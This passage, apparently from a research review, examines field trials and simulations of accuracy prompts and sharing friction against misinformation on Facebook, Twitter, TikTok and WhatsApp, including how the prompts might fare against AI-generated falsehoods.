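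The trial covered 33,043,471 American users from 19 January to 10 February 2023. Meta showed a random half of them accuracy prompts in place of an average of 3.2 ads each over the three weeks, while the other half saw ordinary ads. Some users got an image with tips for thinking critically before sharing, and some got a nine-second video that asked them to "check for accuracy". The rest got a random choice of the tips, a poll about how important accuracy is, or a message that 88% of Americans think accurate online news is important. Meta included about 350,000 extra users who had repeatedly shared posts that fact-checkers had marked as misinformation.

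Meta counted a post as misinformation if fact-checkers, a representative panel of users or Meta's own classifier had flagged it. The main outcome was whether a user shared at least one such post in the hour after the first prompt or, for control users, in the hour after they would have seen it.

The proportion of users who shared misinformation during the hour measured was 1.8% lower in the prompted group. Among users who had shared at least one flagged post in the week before the trial, it was 2.6% lower, and among everyone else there was no detectable change. These recent sharers made up 6.4% of the control group but two-thirds of the control users who shared misinformation in that hour, so the overall fall is about two-thirds of theirs.

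Lin and colleagues also published the underlying counts. In the control group, 23,318 of 1,064,781 recent sharers posted misinformation in the hour, compared with 22,684 of 1,063,530 in the prompted group. For every million recent sharers who were due to see a prompt, about 570 fewer posted misinformation in the next hour.

Two other results support the idea that the prompts worked by making people think about accuracy. When Meta later asked users whether they had recently thought about the accuracy of posts they read on Facebook, prompted users were 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points more likely to say yes, depending on the group. This is weak support because only about 2% of people answer such surveys. More convincingly, recent sharers shared 2.9% fewer misinformation posts in the hour but only 0.6% fewer other posts, a change that was not significant, so the prompts did not simply reduce all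 sharing.

### What happened over three weeks

Lin and colleagues found no detectable effect over the full three weeks. Their main measure was poorly suited to detecting one, because it recorded only whether a user had shared any misinformation. About 73% of recent sharers in the control group shared at least one flagged post in that time, and the measure would miss a drop from ten such posts to nine. The supplement also gives the number of misinformation posts, which fell by 0.2% among recent sharers, with a confidence interval from a 0.5% fall to a 0.1% rise.

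A rough calculation shows why the effect could vanish even if every prompt worked. Suppose that a prompt affects only the session in which the user sees it, and that the user opens Facebook once a day, which makes 21 sessions in three weeks. If 3.2 of those sessions contain a prompt and each prompt cuts false sharing by 2.6%, the cut over the whole period is:

2.6% × 3.2 / 21 ≈ 0.4%

For a user with three sessions a day, it would be about 0.13%. To get the full 2.6%, Meta would have to show a prompt in every session, and the prompts would have to keep working when people saw them that often.

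The confidence interval includes a 0.4% reduction, so the three-week result is consistent with the one-hour result. But judging by the interval's width, the trial had roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting a reduction that large, so its null result is mild evidence that the total effect of 3.2 prompts was smaller than 0.4%.

### Three ads a day on Twitter

The academic team had already run its trial between October 2021 and April 2022, with much more frequent prompts. It bought ads on Twitter and rotated 50 silent videos that all mentioned accuracy, so that people wouldn't learn to ignore them. Users who saw the ads got about three a day. The team ran the same campaign as four separate experiments on different groups, each with a randomly chosen control group:

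- 32,888 mostly American users who had recently linked to low-quality news sites (8 days)
- 23,833 mostly Canadian users who had recently posted hashtags linked to the trucker protest against COVID-19 mandates in Ottawa (22 days)
- 19,042 mostly American users who had recently posted about the "deep state" (9 days)
- 81,290 users who had linked to low-quality sites in earlier months but not in the three weeks before the experiment (12 days)

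In most of the experiments, the team counted retweets without comment that linked to a low-quality site, one that scored 0.70 or less on a 0-to-1 scale built from expert ratings. For the Canadian group, the team counted protest hashtags instead.

In the three groups of recent sharers combined, users assigned to the ads shared 3.7% less low-quality content than the control group. Twitter showed the ads to only about 60% of the assigned users, and dividing by that proportion gives a 6.3% reduction among those who saw them. An outside organisation that buys ads should expect a reduction of about 3.7%. A platform could put a prompt in everyone's feed, so it could achieve something closer to 6.3%.

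The team found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans, although the sample had about three Republicans for every Democrat. It also detected no fall in other sharing. Among users who had not recently shared low-quality links, the ads had no significant effect, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction to the one intended. The pooled effect across all four experiments was also indistinguishable from zero.

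| Group and period | Change in misinformation or low-quality sharing | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, all users, one hour | −1.8% | −3.2% to −0.3% |
| Facebook, recent sharers, one hour | −2.6% | −4.4% to −0.8% |
| Facebook, recent sharers, three weeks | −0.2% | −0.5% to +0.1% |
| Twitter, recent sharers assigned to ads | −3.7% | −6.0% to −1.3% |
| Twitter, recent sharers reached by ads | −6.3% | −10.1% to −2.3% |
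| Twitter, no recent low-quality sharing | +1.6% | −0.6% to +3.9% |
| Twitter, all four experiments | −0.8% | −2.5% to +0.8% |

(The one-hour Facebook rows give the proportion of users who shared any misinformation, and the other rows give the amount shared. The Facebook intervals come from dividing the published ones by the control group's rate.)

Leaving the fourth group out of the main result deserves suspicion, because the team chose how to combine the experiments after collecting all the data, but there are good reasons to accept it. People who weren't going to share misinformation can't share less of it, and the Facebook trial, run by a different team, showed the same split between recent sharers and everyone else. Pooling also gives most weight to the most precisely measured groups, whether or not they share much misinformation, so the pooled figure isn't a platform-wide estimate either.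 The best reading is that frequent prompts cut low-quality sharing by a few percent among recent sharers and have no measurable effect on other users.

The team did not preregister the first experiment. It registered the Canadian one before collecting data, but in a hurry during the protest and without specifying the statistical model. It registered the other two after collecting the data but before analysing them. One registered measure, the proportion of each user's retweets that were low-quality, showed no significant change. That measure is noisier than a simple count, but the result is still a reason to treat 3.7% as less secure than its p-value of 0.002 suggests.

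Reports of these trials tend to omit the qualifications. Glauser, for example, describes a Twitter study of over 157,000 users that found a reduction of up to 6.3%. The 157,000 includes the fourth group, in which the ads had no effect, while the 6.3% comes from the other 75,763 users. Glauser also gives the 2.6% from Facebook but not the three-week result. Judging a claim based on these trials requires knowing which users it covers, how often they saw a prompt and how long the researchers followed them.

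### How long a prompt lasts and whether it wears out

Nobody has measured exactly how long the effect of one prompt lasts. The Facebook trial found an effect within an hour and none over three weeks. The Twitter message had an effect over 24 hours, but the researchers didn't know when anyone read it, so the whole effect could have come in the first few minutes after reading. Lin and colleagues think the effect of a single prompt probably doesn't last much beyond the browsing session.

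Accuracy prompts might become less effective with repetition. The Twitter ads provide the only long run of repeated prompts on a real platform, and the team found no sign that the effect shrank from day to day. But the confidence interval for the daily change extends to about 0.2 percentage points in either direction. If the effect had shrunk by that much each day, the entire 3.7% would have disappeared in about 19 days, and only the Canadian campaign lasted that long. The data are therefore consistent with both a stable effect and one that would disappear within a month.

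The team also did not analyse what users shared after the ads stopped, although its plan for the Canadian experiment mentioned doing so. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, list persistence and habituation among the questions that need more work. A platform running prompts for a year would be relying on three weeks of evidence, so it should keep a randomly chosen control group for as long as the prompts run.

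### How many users a trial needs

Detecting small effects on rare behaviour requires very large trials. In the Facebook results, the 2.6% relative fall among recent sharers was an absolute fall of 5.7 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). About 2.2% of control users must therefore have shared misinformation in the hour (5.7 / 0.026 ≈ 219 basis points), which matches the published counts.

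The standard formula for the number of users in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ is the control group's rate and p₂ is the prompted group's rate. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With p₁ = 0.0219 and p₂ = 0.0213 (a gap of 0.00057 before rounding), n is about 1.02 million.

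A platform would therefore need about a million recent sharers in each group. Meta had just enough, with 1.06 million per group, but it had to enrol 33 million people because recent sharers made up about 6.4% of its sample.

The number of users required is also inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so detecting a fall of 1.3% instead of 2.6% takes four times as many. The Facebook trial therefore couldn't show which ad worked best. The fall was 1.0% for the tips and 3.4% for each of the other two versions, but each version reached only about 350,000 recent sharers, and the differences were not significant. These results are not enough reason for a platform to drop the tips.

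The Twitter team could use only about 38,000 users per group because it measured a more informative outcome. It chose people who shared a lot of low-quality content, counted their posts over 8 to 22 days, and adjusted for how much each person had shared before the ads began. Most of a trial's noise comes from differences between heavy and light sharers, and the adjustment removes much of that noise.

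### Ways a field trial can mislead

The most damaging problem is that people assigned to see a prompt may never see it. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme case in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*. They ran two preregistered ad campaigns on Twitter, in September 2021 and September 2022, aimed at 967,640 users. The treatment group was meant to see a 30-second video on spotting emotional manipulation, not an accuracy prompt, and the control group was meant to see a video about how children learn.

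The study found no meaningful effect. In the first campaign, about 0.47% of each group's tweets with links led to unreliable sites. But the researchers estimated that, for privacy reasons, Twitter showed ads to only about 30% of the people on a list and filled the rest of the audience with other users it considered a match. Only about a quarter of the targeted users saw a video. These figures imply that about 7.5% of the people whose tweets the researchers analysed had been exposed, and nobody could tell which ones.

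Suppose a video cuts false sharing by 6.3% among the people who see it. If 60% of the treatment group see it, the measured fall is 3.8%. If only 7.5% see it, the measured fall is less than 0.5%, and a trial would need 64 times as many users to detect it. The researchers attribute their result to users not seeing the video, rather than to the video being ineffective. Their result isn't evidence against accuracy prompts, which they didn't test.

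Their account also casts doubt on the other Twitter trial, which ran between their two campaigns. If Twitter had matched users just as loosely for Lin and colleagues, only about 18% of the treatment group (30% of the 60%) would have seen the ads. A 3.7% fall across the whole group would then imply a fall of about 20% among those who saw them, which is twice the survey effect and not credible for an ad people can scroll past. Either Twitter's matching worked better for Lin and colleagues, or part of the 3.7% fall was due to chance.

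Rough classification of posts also understates real effects. The Twitter trial mostly judged links by the site they led to, so it counted an accurate story on a poor site as low-quality. If a third of the posts counted as low-quality were in fact accurate, and prompts cut only the false ones by 6%, the measured fall would be 4%. The results held across a range of cut-offs for low-quality sites, but no cut-off can identify a fabricated image or video that someone uploads without a link. Meta rated whole posts, including those without links, so its trial is the better guide for such content. Neither trial reported results separately for AI-generated falsehoods.

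The Facebook trial also measured the added effect of prompts on a platform already acting against misinformation. In the posts of habitual misinformation sharers, resharing almost stopped once fact-checkers had marked a post and Meta had started labelling it and warning people who tried to share it. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its partnership with fact-checkers, as Glauser reports. More false posts may now stay unlabelled for longer, so prompts might prevent more sharing, but no published trial has tested prompts under the new arrangement.

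Spillover between groups is another source of error. If a prompted user decides not to share a false post, some of that user's followers never see it. Some of those followers are in the control group, which then also shares less, so the difference between the groups shrinks. This effect should be small within an hour and larger over three weeks. Small reductions in sharing can also compound as posts pass through a network, and a trial that compares individual users will miss most of that benefit.

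The choice of time window can create an apparent effect as well as hide a real one. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues compared the emotional tone of retweets before and after their second campaign began, using windows that ranged from one hour on each side to the whole study. Over the whole study, the treatment and control groups differed significantly on most emotions. In shorter windows some differences changed direction, and with one hour on each side the differences almost disappeared. Since so few users had seen the video, nearly all of these differences must have been noise. A researcher who chose the window after seeing the results could have reported either a success or a failure.

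They criticise the field for celebrating very short-term effects and leaving out later data that show those effects fading. Some of these researchers also wrote the sceptical replication of the survey results, but the criticism is fair. It applies only partly to the Facebook trial. One hour is a sensible window if prompts work by holding attention, and Lin and colleagues also reported the null result over three weeks. But they don't report having chosen the one-hour window in advance, so the 2.6% result needs a replication with a preregistered window.

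That replication would probably have to come from a platform. Grüning, Kamin and colleagues (2025), in *Independently testing prosocial interventions*, cite an estimate that only 2% of trust-and-safety studies were run in the field. They add that platforms test such measures regularly, but mostly in private, and publish only selected results. Published trials may therefore make these measures look more effective than platforms have found them to be.

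Independent researchers face higher barriers on X than the Twitter team did in 2021. For *Follow Nudges without Budges*, Kurek, Budak and colleagues (2025) bought ads on X that asked followers of health misinformation accounts to follow a health authority instead. X typically found only 8,000 to 9,000 of every 20,000 users they uploaded. The ads cost $978 for 28,582 views, so the roughly 765,000 views behind the main Twitter result would cost about $26,000 at the same price. Measuring what people did next was a harder problem, because X had restricted the data that researchers could collect. The team could not reliably see who had followed the recommended accounts and had to count clicks on the ads. Clicks would not show whether an accuracy prompt worked, because the prompt is meant to change what people share later.

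## Adding friction to the share button

In field trials, accuracy prompts reduced misinformation sharing by a few percent, and only among people who already shared it. Sharing friction can work even when readers don't spot a falsehood, but some kinds work mainly by making people think. Like accuracy prompts, those kinds should be less effective against convincing fakes, because readers may not recognize them as false even after thinking.

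| Design | Example | Decision it changes | Can it tell true posts from false ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause with a question | "Share anyway?" | Whether to go ahead with a share | Only as well as the user can |
| Request to open the article | Twitter's read-first prompt | Whether to share an article unread | Only if the article gives the falsehood away |
| Request for a comment | Twitter's quote prompt of 2020 | Whether to share without adding anything | No |
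| Warning on unverified posts | TikTok's banner and pop-up | Whether to share a post that fact-checkers couldn't confirm | Partly, because fact-checkers pick the posts |
| Cap on forwarding | WhatsApp's five-chat limit | How many chats to send a message to | No, but it can single out messages that have already travelled far |

Only the warning is content-specific.

### Pauses

In *Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false can help*, Fazio (2020) tested a demanding pause on 501 Americans from Mechanical Turk. They saw 24 political headlines, half of them true, and rated from 1 to 6 how likely they were to share each one. Before each rating, one group had to type an explanation of how they knew the headline was true or false.

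The explanation task lowered participants' average willingness to share false headlines from 2.11 to 1.79 and left it almost unchanged for true ones (2.17 without the task, 2.20 with it). Measured from the bottom of the scale, the drop for false headlines is 29%, about three times the reduction from accuracy prompts in the pooled surveys. This comparison favors the explanation task because participants did it for every headline, while most accuracy prompts appear once. No platform could ask for a written explanation before every share.

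Fazio suggests that explaining may show people how little they know, slow them down, or signal that accuracy is expected, but the experiment can't separate these effects. Someone who believes a fabricated video could explain that they saw it happen. Fazio also warns that the results may differ when it is less obvious which stories are suspect. The task worked better on false headlines participants were seeing for the first time (a fall of 0.42 points) than on ones they had seen minutes earlier (0.22), so a platform would do best to interrupt people soon after a post appears.

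An extra click is a more realistic pause. In *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth*, Guriev, Henry and colleagues (2023) showed two true and two false political tweets to 3,501 American Twitter users during the 2022 midterm campaign and asked whether they wanted to retweet one of them. In the control group, 28.0% chose a false tweet and 29.7% a true one. Among users who learned that they would have to confirm their choice on another screen, the share choosing a false tweet was 3.6 percentage points (about 13%) lower, and the share choosing a true one did not detectably change.

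The study's design complicates both results. Guriev and colleagues counted the first click, before the confirmation screen appeared, so they measured how much the announcement of an extra step deterred people. Participants could also share only one tweet, so some who gave up a false one may have switched to a true one, which would hide a loss of true shares. Using a model of why people share, they concluded that the effort of an extra step reduces true and false sharing alike, and that the selectivity came from users thinking more about their reputation. The extra click encouraged such thinking less than any other intervention they tested.

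In *Informative Integrity Frictions in Social Networks*, Garcia-Pueyo, Guthrie and colleagues (2022), all Facebook employees, describe a pop-up that Facebook showed users when they tried to share a link mentioning COVID-19. It gave basic information about the website behind the link, pointed to Facebook's COVID-19 page, and offered the buttons "Continue" and "Go back". Software chose the links by matching words, so the pop-up appeared for both true and false stories. A control group of the same size did not see the pop-up.

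Users abandoned 45.8% of the interrupted shares. They pressed "Go back" only 4.5% of the time, and otherwise clicked outside the pop-up, which also cancelled the share. Some of them may have only wanted to close the pop-up and then tried to share again, but the paper has no count of these retries.

| | All views | Views of posts that fact-checkers had marked as misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| All links | −0.44% | −5.25% |
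| Health links | −1.53% | −12.90% |

These cuts in misinformation are larger than any from accuracy prompts on Facebook, and surprisingly selective given that the pop-up doesn't depend on whether a link is true. Perhaps misinformation relies on resharing more than other links do, or the details about the website put people off the worst sources. But the test compared what the two groups of users saw, while the pop-up changed what they shared, and Garcia-Pueyo and colleagues don't explain why interrupting people's shares would reduce misinformation in their own feeds. They also published no user numbers or confidence intervals, so the figures are best read as a company's report that the pop-up worked, with the size of the effect uncertain.

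### Twitter's changes to the retweet button

In June 2020 Twitter began asking users who were about to retweet an article they had not opened whether they wanted to read it first. According to The Publisher Newsletter, the prompt only checked whether the user had opened the link. McLoughlin and colleagues later found that people were more willing to share outrageous misinformation without reading it, which fits the idea behind the prompt. The prompt helps most when a headline misrepresents its article. If the whole article is AI-generated, a reader who opens it finds the same falsehood at greater length, and an image or video uploaded directly has no article to open. No outside study seems to have measured whether the prompt reduced the sharing of misinformation, and it is unclear whether X still shows it.

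Outside researchers did evaluate Twitter's other change. On 20 October 2020, two weeks before the US presidential election, Twitter replaced the one-click retweet with a window that invited users to add a comment, which would turn the retweet into a quote post. *Sharing News Left and Right* (Ershov and Morales, 2024) used more than 160,000 tweets by American news outlets to compare retweets before and after the change.

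Retweets of the outlets' posts fell by more than 15% on average. Outlets that independent raters had classed as less factual lost no more than the more factual ones, and if anything lost less. Political leaning made a larger difference. Retweets fell by about 20% for liberal outlets and 5% for conservative ones. If the two sides had started with equal numbers of retweets, the conservative share would have risen from 50% to about 54%.

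Ershov and Morales attribute the gap to conservative users changing their sharing less than liberal users did in response to the prompt. Similarly, the change reduced retweets less for college football teams from mainly Republican counties. Clicks from Twitter to the outlets' websites also fell, especially for liberal outlets, so quote posts did not bring in enough readers to make up for the lost retweets.

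The study has no randomised control group, and much else changed on Twitter in the last weeks of the election campaign, so the 15% figure is less certain than the differences between outlets, which all faced the same campaign. The study also rated whole outlets rather than individual stories, which could hide some benefit. Still, the result is close to what unselective friction would produce, plus a political bias that Twitter had not intended. Twitter restored the old retweet button before the end of 2020. In *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media*, Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues (2023) write that the test had "limited success".

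### TikTok's warning on unverified videos

TikTok adds sharing friction only to videos that fact-checkers have reviewed without reaching a conclusion. Gina Hernandez, a product manager at the company, described the design in early 2021. Viewers see a banner labeling the content as unverified, and anyone who tries to share the video gets a reminder with the choices "cancel" and "share anyway". TikTok removes videos that fact-checkers find to be false, but some of the videos that carry the warning may turn out to be true.

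In TikTok's test, viewers shared flagged videos 24% less and liked them 7% less. Irrational Labs, the consultancy that helped design the feature, confirms in *How behavioral science reduced the spread of misinformation on TikTok* that the 24% is a comparison with a control group. Neither company's announcement gives the number of users or the length of the test. The fall in likes suggests that the banner had an effect by itself, because viewers could like a video without getting past a pop-up. The 24% is therefore the combined effect of a warning and an extra step, and it would be a mistake to expect the same reduction from a plain "Share anyway?" prompt on every video.

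The warning also works only after a fact-checker has reviewed the video, and a fake may spread before then. TikTok rolled the feature out worldwide, but it is unclear whether the company still uses it.

### WhatsApp's limits on forwarding

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that even the company can't read them, which rules out friction based on content. It limits forwarding instead. Until July 2018, a user could forward a message to as many as 256 people at once, according to MIT Technology Review. WhatsApp then began testing limits after mob killings in India that followed rumours in its groups. In January 2019 it announced a worldwide maximum of five chats at a time in an update to *More changes to forwarding* (2018). In April 2020 it cut this to one chat for messages that users had already forwarded many times.

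These limits are still the best example of friction that has lasted. Liu, Rahimian and Garimella (2025), in *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*, describe both as current. The accompanying label, "Forwarded many times", appears once a message has passed through a chain of five or more chats, according to WhatsApp's *How to prevent the spread of misinformation*. The label does little as a warning, since Loughborough University's *Misinformation on Personal Messaging*, which surveyed 2,000 people in the UK, found that few understood WhatsApp's forwarding labels that way.

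WhatsApp said that total forwards fell by 25% worldwide after the earlier limits. The figure covers all forwards, including prayers, jokes and accurate news, so it shows that the limits reduced forwarding but not how they affected misinformation.

Outside researchers have had to study that question indirectly. *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) simulated the spread of a message through real networks of public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. One random user forwarded the message to a limited number of groups, and everyone in those groups then had some chance of forwarding it in turn. Lowering the limit from 256 groups to 5 slowed the spread tenfold, and up to a hundredfold in some runs, but a highly viral message still reached almost everyone.

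A delay can still limit a message's reach, because people lose interest in posts. In the same data, 80% of images circulated for no more than two days. A message that needs a week to cross the network will often stop circulating before then, but it will get across if people keep forwarding it. In a version of the simulation that cut messages off after a set time, a message with the five-group limit still reached more than half of users if it lasted 100 rounds. Melo and colleagues proposed using the delay to identify messages that keep spreading and switch off forwarding for them.

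The limit also applies to the number of chats, so when groups could have 256 members, five forwards could still reach 1,280 people. Users can then forward the same message to five more chats. In *Don't Break the Chain*, Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024) studied about 10 million messages from 1,101 Brazilian political groups and found the limits easy to get around. Of the duplicated media that should have carried the "forwarded many times" label, 59% did not. Saving a video and sending it as a new message, for example, presumably restarts the count.

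Liu and colleagues give the best indication of how well the one-chat limit targets misinformation. They collected more than 5 million messages from 5,953 groups in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, donated by 3,500 users, and a professional fact-checker classified 2,019 items that carried the many-times label. About a fifth (401) were misinformation, and 1,149 were ordinary material such as greetings, advertising and religious messages. Harmful messages, including hate speech and propaganda, spread further and through more steps than ordinary ones, even though the limits were already in force. A limit on heavily forwarded messages therefore targets the right part of the network, but most of the messages it slows there aren't false.

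Apart from any effect on fakes, caps could also improve the mix of true and false messages by limiting how much messages change as people pass them on. Jahn and colleagues summarise a 2022 model by Matthew Jackson, Suraj Malladi and David McAdams in which each step may alter a message, by accident or on purpose. In the model, capping either the number of steps or the number of recipients per step raises the ratio of true messages to false ones. As an illustration, if each step has a 5% chance of corrupting a message, 77% of messages are intact after 5 steps but only 36% after 20. Limiting recipients helps because it reduces the share of copies made at the last step, where corruption is most likely. If each person forwards a message to five others, 80% of all copies in a five-step chain come from the last step, compared with about half if each person forwards it to two.

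That argument fits rumours that people retell in their own words. Forwarding a video makes an exact copy, so a fake video does not become less accurate as it spreads, and a cap on forwarding can only reduce how many people see it.

### A simulation of friction with and without learning

Jahn and colleagues built a simulation to ask whether friction raises the quality of what circulates. It has 1,000 simulated users, called agents, who follow one another in a network with a few very popular accounts. Every post has a quality score and an engagement score between 0 and 1. The model draws the two independently and makes low scores more common, so the average new post scores one third on each. When an agent has a turn:

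1. It posts something new with probability 0.5. Otherwise it tries to reshare one of the 15 most recent posts in its feed.
2. Friction stops the reshare with probability *f*, and from then on the agent counts as having met friction.
3. If nothing stops it, an agent that has never met friction picks a post at random, with more engaging posts more likely to win.
4. An agent that has met friction before picks by quality instead with probability ℓ, which stands for how well it learned. The rest of the time it still picks by engagement.

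Suppose a feed contains only two posts, a lurid one (engagement 0.8, quality 0.2) and a dull but good one (engagement 0.2, quality 0.6). An agent that chooses in proportion to engagement reshares the lurid post 80% of the time, and the expected quality of what it reshares is 0.28. If it chooses in proportion to quality instead, it reshares the lurid post 25% of the time, and the expected quality rises to 0.50.

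Jahn and colleagues ran 813 combinations of *f* and ℓ, 50 times each. When agents learned nothing (ℓ = 0), friction reduced the number of reshares but did not raise average quality at any value of *f*. With *f* at 0.1, which blocked one attempted reshare in ten, average quality rose to about 0.41 if agents applied the lesson half the time and 0.47 if they always did, the latter more than a third above the level without learning. Raising *f* beyond 0.1 did not improve quality further, and high values lowered it.

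The model assumes that friction stops reshares at random, regardless of the post, so its first result is that friction removes good and bad reshares in equal proportion.

The second result occurs because agents learn permanently from a single encounter with friction. At *f* = 0.1, an agent has a 5% chance of meeting friction on each turn, so about 92% have met it after 50 turns. With more friction, few additional agents learn, and those who have already learned reshare fewer good posts. Reshares make up about 47% of what agents put into feeds when *f* is 0.1, but only 9% when *f* is 0.9. The rest is new material of average quality.

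The advice to use a little friction therefore depends on agents never forgetting what they learn from it. They may fail to apply the lesson on a given turn, but they are as likely to apply it on their thousandth turn as on their second. If learning fades as quickly as the effect of an accuracy prompt seems to, a platform would have to repeat the friction often, and the best level could be higher than one in ten.

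Jahn and colleagues also assume that an agent that learns can see a post's true quality. A user who has learned to look for quality but can't tell a convincing AI-generated falsehood from a real post would choose by how good the post seems, so the limits of accuracy prompts would apply here too. Jahn and colleagues call their results preliminary and propose a field experiment in which a quiz on the platform's rules interrupts some shares. The simulation is most useful for its negative result, that friction can cut sharing without improving the mix of posts shared, since Twitter's quote prompt had the same effect.

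### The cost to true posts

The cost of content-neutral friction to true posts depends on how much of what people share is false. Suppose that an extra step cuts all sharing by 10%, and take 1,000 shares on each of two platforms:

| | Half of shares are false | 5% of shares are false |
|---|---|---|
| False shares | 500 → 450 | 50 → 45 |
| True shares | 500 → 450 | 950 → 855 |
| True shares lost per false share prevented | 1 | 19 |
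| Proportion false afterwards | 50% | 5% |

In general, the platform loses (1 − p)/p true shares for each false one it prevents, where p is the proportion of shares that are false. If 5% of shares are false, friction is worthwhile only if an average false share does more than 19 times as much harm as an average true share does good. That may be plausible for a fabricated video of a bank run, but it is hard to believe for celebrity gossip. Accuracy prompts avoid most of this loss because they left true sharing roughly unchanged in the surveys.

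The table leaves out compounding, which can favour friction. The 10% cut removes 29% of a post's total shares at a reshare rate of 0.8, but only 6% at a rate of 0.4. If false posts had the higher rate and true posts the lower, the second platform would lose about 4 true shares for each false one it prevented, instead of 19. Liu and colleagues' finding that harmful messages pass through more steps gives some support to that assumption. But less factual outlets on Twitter lost no more retweets than the others.

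A platform can use the same effect deliberately by adding friction only after a post has spread through several steps, as WhatsApp does. This spares the great majority of true posts. It also slows convincing fakes that nobody has recognised, which accuracy prompts and fact-checkers' warnings would not do in time. True news that many people want to pass on, such as an evacuation order, will also be slowed, so a platform would want a way to exempt official sources.

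### Clicking through, and the loss of engagement

Users get used to friction. Among Facebook users who saw the COVID-19 pop-up at least ten times, the proportion of shares they abandoned fell by 25 percentage points between the first time and the tenth, levelling off at around the fifth. Garcia-Pueyo and colleagues reasonably take the levelling as a sign that the pop-up stays useful, but a trial in which most users see it once or twice will overstate its effect after a month.

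The high rate of abandoned shares seems to fit Ceylan and colleagues' idea that an extra step interrupts habitual sharing. But pressing "Continue" can become a habit too, soonest for the people who share most. A cap on forwarding can't wear off in this way because it has no button to press, although users can learn to evade it. Software that runs an account can also click "Continue".

Platforms also lose activity when they add friction. Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) argue in *The case against efficiency* that platforms favour speed because it brings advertising revenue and engagement, often at the expense of deliberation and trust. The size of the loss varies widely. Facebook's pop-up, which appeared only on links about COVID-19, reduced views of all links by 0.44%. Twitter's quote prompt, which applied to every retweet, reduced retweets of news outlets by more than 15% and lasted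 about two months. WhatsApp's forwarding limits reduced all forwards by a quarter, but the company kept them, having presented them from the start as a way to keep the service focused on private messages between close contacts.

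## Checking whether AI-generated falsehoods look false to readers

An accuracy prompt only gets readers to use the judgment they already have, so its effect on AI-generated falsehoods depends on how true those falsehoods look to them.

### The headline-by-headline result

Pennycook and colleagues found in three experiments that accuracy prompts cut sharing most for the headlines that looked least accurate. The pooled analysis of American surveys tested this on 357 headlines from 15 of its 20 experiments, using accuracy ratings from people who had not done the sharing task. The pooled correlation between a headline's perceived accuracy and the prompt's effect on sharing it was 0.77 and did not vary significantly between experiments.

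The correlation covers true and false headlines together, so part of it reflects the fact that prompts reduce false sharing more than true sharing. Participants never saw the fact-checkers' verdicts, so if a false headline looked as accurate as a true one, an accuracy prompt gave them no reason to treat the two differently. The researchers acknowledge this limit and recommend that future experiments measure how believable their headlines are.

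### Turning appearance into a prediction

Across the 20 experiments, prompts changed willingness to share by −0.034 for false headlines and by +0.006 for true ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *x* be how far an AI-generated falsehood lies from the typical false headline towards the typical true one in perceived accuracy. At *x* = 0 it looks as false as ordinary misinformation, and at *x* = 1 it looks as true as real news. A straight line between the two averages gives:

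predicted change in sharing = −0.034 + 0.040*x*

Suppose readers rate typical false headlines 2.0 for accuracy on average, typical true ones 3.0 and an AI-generated falsehood 2.5. Then *x* is 0.5 and the predicted change is −0.014, a cut of about 4% from the unprompted average of 0.341, compared with 10% for ordinary falsehoods. At *x* = 0.85 the predicted cut is zero. If the falsehood looks less plausible than ordinary misinformation, *x* is negative and the cut is larger than 10%.

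This is an illustration, and nobody has fitted the line to AI-generated content. It rests on several assumptions:

- The effect of a prompt changes in a straight line with perceived accuracy. The correlation shows a regular pattern but not its shape.
- Readers treat AI-generated images and videos as survey participants treated headlines.
- AI-generated falsehoods differ from ordinary ones only in perceived accuracy. If people share them for other reasons, such as amusement, the prediction fails.
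- The small rise for true headlines is real. The data fit anything from about −0.002 to +0.014. At +0.014, prompts would stop working at *x* = 0.71. With no rise at all, they would still have half their effect at *x* = 0.5 and would stop working only at *x* = 1.
- The baseline of 0.341 applies to AI-generated falsehoods too.

The formula also describes survey effects, which were larger than those in the field trials. For a real platform, it is safer to use the formula to estimate the proportion of its usual effect that a prompt keeps, which is about 1 − *x*/0.85.

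### AI-written headlines

The largest study that allows an estimate of *x* is Stefkovics and Gere's *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news* (2026). They surveyed 27,000 people in 27 European countries about the war between Russia and Ukraine. Each participant saw eight short news items, four written by humans and four generated by AI, with half of each kind real and half fake. Participants were not told which items were AI-generated. They rated how real each item seemed on a four-point scale and how willing they were to share it.

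Perceived accuracy averaged 2.12 for human-made fakes, about 2.18 for AI-generated fakes, and about 2.57 for human-made real news. *x* is therefore 0.06/0.45, or 0.13, and other figures in the paper give values from 0.11 to 0.14. The formula predicts that a prompt would cut sharing of the AI-generated fakes by 8% to 9%, almost as much as for ordinary falsehoods. Willingness to share the two kinds of fake was also nearly identical.

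The estimate offers only limited reassurance. Each participant judged only two AI-generated fakes, so the small difference may come from those particular items. More importantly, *x* compares AI-generated fakes with other fakes on the same topic, which were already convincing in this survey. Participants rated 34% of the fakes as mostly or completely real, against 57% of the real news. That gap of 23 percentage points is smaller than the 55.9-point gap in the American survey that Pennycook and colleagues used to develop the inattention account, although the two surveys worded their questions differently. A prompt might therefore do little against rumours about the war, whether or not AI wrote them.

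Earlier experiments disagree about whether AI makes falsehoods more believable. In one by Bashardoust and colleagues (2024), 988 people judged fake news items about COVID-19, 20 written by GPT-4 and 20 by humans. They rated the AI-generated items as less accurate but were about as willing to share them, which would put *x* slightly below zero. Stefkovics and Gere also cite work by Spitale and colleagues in which people rated false posts by GPT-3, an older model, as more accurate than false posts by humans. The differences are small in most of this work, and their direction seems to depend on the items researchers choose.

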